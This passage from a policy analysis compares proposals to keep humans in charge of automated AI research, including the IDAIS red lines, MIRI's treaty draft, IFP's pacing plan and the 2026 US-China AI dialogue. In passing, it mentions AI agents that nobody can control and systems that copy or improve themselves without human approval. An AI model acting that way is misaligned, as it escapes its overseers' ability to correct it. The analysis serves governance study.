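A fixed cap would also become looser every year. IFP notes that the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, 100,000 chips could do the same training next year that takes a million today. To keep the cap equally strict, negotiators would have to lower it repeatedly and agree each time on how far.

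The best-known proposal for keeping people in charge of AI research comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", which also ruled out building a new system of similar or greater ability without that approval and assistance.

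How much this line would forbid depends on how one reads a few words. An engineer who clicks "approve" on a plan that agents wrote has given approval but hardly any assistance. "Able to" is stricter, because it rules out a model that could do the research alone, even if its developer never let it. A developer might break that rule by accident if a model turned out more capable than expected. On a looser reading, the line would have permitted everything Anthropic was publicly known to be doing in 2026. A treaty would have to choose between the two readings. The scientists could not bind their governments, so the statement mostly shows that experts from both countries can agree on the wording.

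### Halting the path to superintelligence

The draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 goes furthest. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it can continue safely, while still allowing people to use existing models. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

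The training limit would soon fail without the restrictions on research. If efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year, in two years a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that takes 10^26 today. The halt would cover automated research more fully than a cap on chips because it would forbid the improvements themselves, whether people or AI agents found them. Of the proposed agreements, it would also best address a rival's fear that the other side might lose control of its AI.

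States could not enforce such a low limit by satellite. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in about a month, and the site housing them could look like a supermarket from outside. The draft therefore relies on tracking chips, and would require states to move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s into a monitored site.

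A state that left would need months to train a new frontier model, so this agreement has a longer breakout time than the cap on chips. However, states might keep making chips during the halt, so a state that left after five years could make a much bigger jump than it could have made at the start. Its rivals would probably see its departure as the start of a bid for dominance. The MIRI researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

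### The calls to pace AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of slowing down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say when anyone should slow down.

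In August, IFP examined the letter's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response. It found empirical support for the first but thought the evidence for the other two was more qualitative. It also found "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies.

In IFP's own version, governments and companies would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. Nothing would slow down until a company crossed one. The government would then encourage that company to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, making its models safer, or helping society withstand the effects of AI, for instance by strengthening cyber defences.

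A rival could check part of this plan fairly easily, because people outside the laboratory can observe the use of chips that serve customers. But IFP designed the plan to manage domestic risk, and a laboratory that followed it could still improve its models much faster than laboratories do today. IFP gives the example of avoiding daily jumps like Claude Mythos, which would still allow monthly ones. A Chinese government that feared a widening American lead would not find that very reassuring.

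In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take only the first alone. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law unless the government approves the arrangement, and companies can't negotiate for their countries. IFP also counts Sam Altman, Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among those who have said they would support managing the pace. Saying so publicly makes their support more credible, but each of them can do that without giving anything up while the others keep going.

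### The case against slowing down

Slower progress would delay the benefits of better AI. IFP cites economic growth and new treatments for diseases, and says that no one should take a decision to slow down lightly. It argues that companies could use the same people and chips to spread the benefits of existing models. That is a good answer for a brief slowdown, since companies are still learning to use the models they have, but a weaker one for a long slowdown, because some benefits may need models that do not exist yet.

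The restrictions might also be unnecessary. If full automation only kept AI progress at its present pace, a strict cap on AI-run research would slow it without removing any special danger. IFP's thresholds are meant to deal with this possibility.

If one country slowed down alone, less cautious developers elsewhere would gain ground. If American companies went at half speed and Chinese companies kept their current pace, the eight-month lead that IFP estimates would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 16 months. With a two-year lead, American companies could stay at half speed for four years. In practice the lead would last longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would slow down too.

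IFP therefore wants to lengthen the lead. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that tighter export controls could raise this to well over a hundred times. Combined with measures against distillation and theft, these controls might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. This would give American companies more room for caution, but it would also give China a much stronger reason to fear them, since the lead would be three times as long. IFP believes the longer lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. That is plausible, but a frightened government may turn to sabotage instead of bargaining.

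Without a careful plan, governments might adopt cruder limits. Fourteen American states are considering pauses on data centres, according to IFP, and New York has stopped issuing permits for the largest new ones. A rival could confirm a construction ban from satellite images, which makes it one of the easiest limits to verify. But a ban would hold back hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories, and it would not stop a developer from switching its existing chips to research.

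The American government has shown little interest in slowing down. In June Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After the September summit Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He also wants more data centres and has announced penalties for companies that build them abroad. If he enforced the penalties, a rival would at least have fewer countries to search for American chips.

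Beijing's position is less explicit. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should develop and govern AI together and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He spoke of common rules and standards but not of going slower. A slowdown at current levels would keep China in second place, and China would have good reason to suspect that this was the aim. Washington's chip controls add to the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

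### What the two governments agreed in September

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments each published an account of the visit. The passages on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost sentence for sentence. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another session in November, and a communication channel for incidents.

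The two governments' accounts differ mainly in the name. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, wherever Beijing wrote "AI", and said that the leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the MIRI researchers reserve it for AI far beyond human ability. An American official could therefore understand a treaty to halt "superintelligence" quite differently from its drafters.

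The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, set up the dialogue and have already held a first session. It therefore has senior leaders who meet regularly, but a dispute over tariffs could stop it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

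Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. The American and Soviet governments had settled what would count in their own 1971 agreement by tying their promise to a possible nuclear detonation.

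### What Shenzhen added

Bessent described American hopes for the next round on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said their interests would not always coincide.

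Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. That day Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents.

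On 20 November, Bessent announced a more specific understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it. The new understanding is broader, but the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention it. The table compares the accounts.

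| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next session (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | Trump and Xi will set up joint ones | No mention |
| Military use (Shenzhen) | No major operation without a person involved | No mention |
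| Human control in general (Shenzhen) | Bessent had hoped to exchange good practices | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |
| Automated AI research | No mention | No mention |

The difference may only reflect what each government wanted to emphasise. But China has not publicly confirmed Trump's guardrails or Bessent's military understanding, so an American official who relied on either would be trusting an American description of a private conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

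### Where automated research is missing

Bessent has come closest to raising the subject. After the September summit, he suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such agents are one danger of automated research, though they can also come from an ordinary test, as in the Australian case. His plan to compare ways of testing models before release would not cover models that a developer never releases, unless the two sides extended it to internal use.

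Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control resembles the scientists' red line of 2024. It could cover automated research, but it could equally cover a weapon or a customer-service program. Chinese negotiators who wanted to raise automated research could start from his demand and propose that a person must approve every frontier training run.

IFP has suggested two topics that would bring the dialogue closer to the problem. The first is the shared guidelines for automated research. The second is which verification technologies each country would accept, and whether the two governments or a third party would use them. Neither topic requires a government to slow anything down, so both could fit Trump's and Xi's stated positions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable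 future".

For now, the channel would suit a case like the Medicare break-in, if the two governments agreed to count it as an incident. Neither government would have promised to tell the other that a laboratory had handed all its research to AI agents if nothing had gone wrong.
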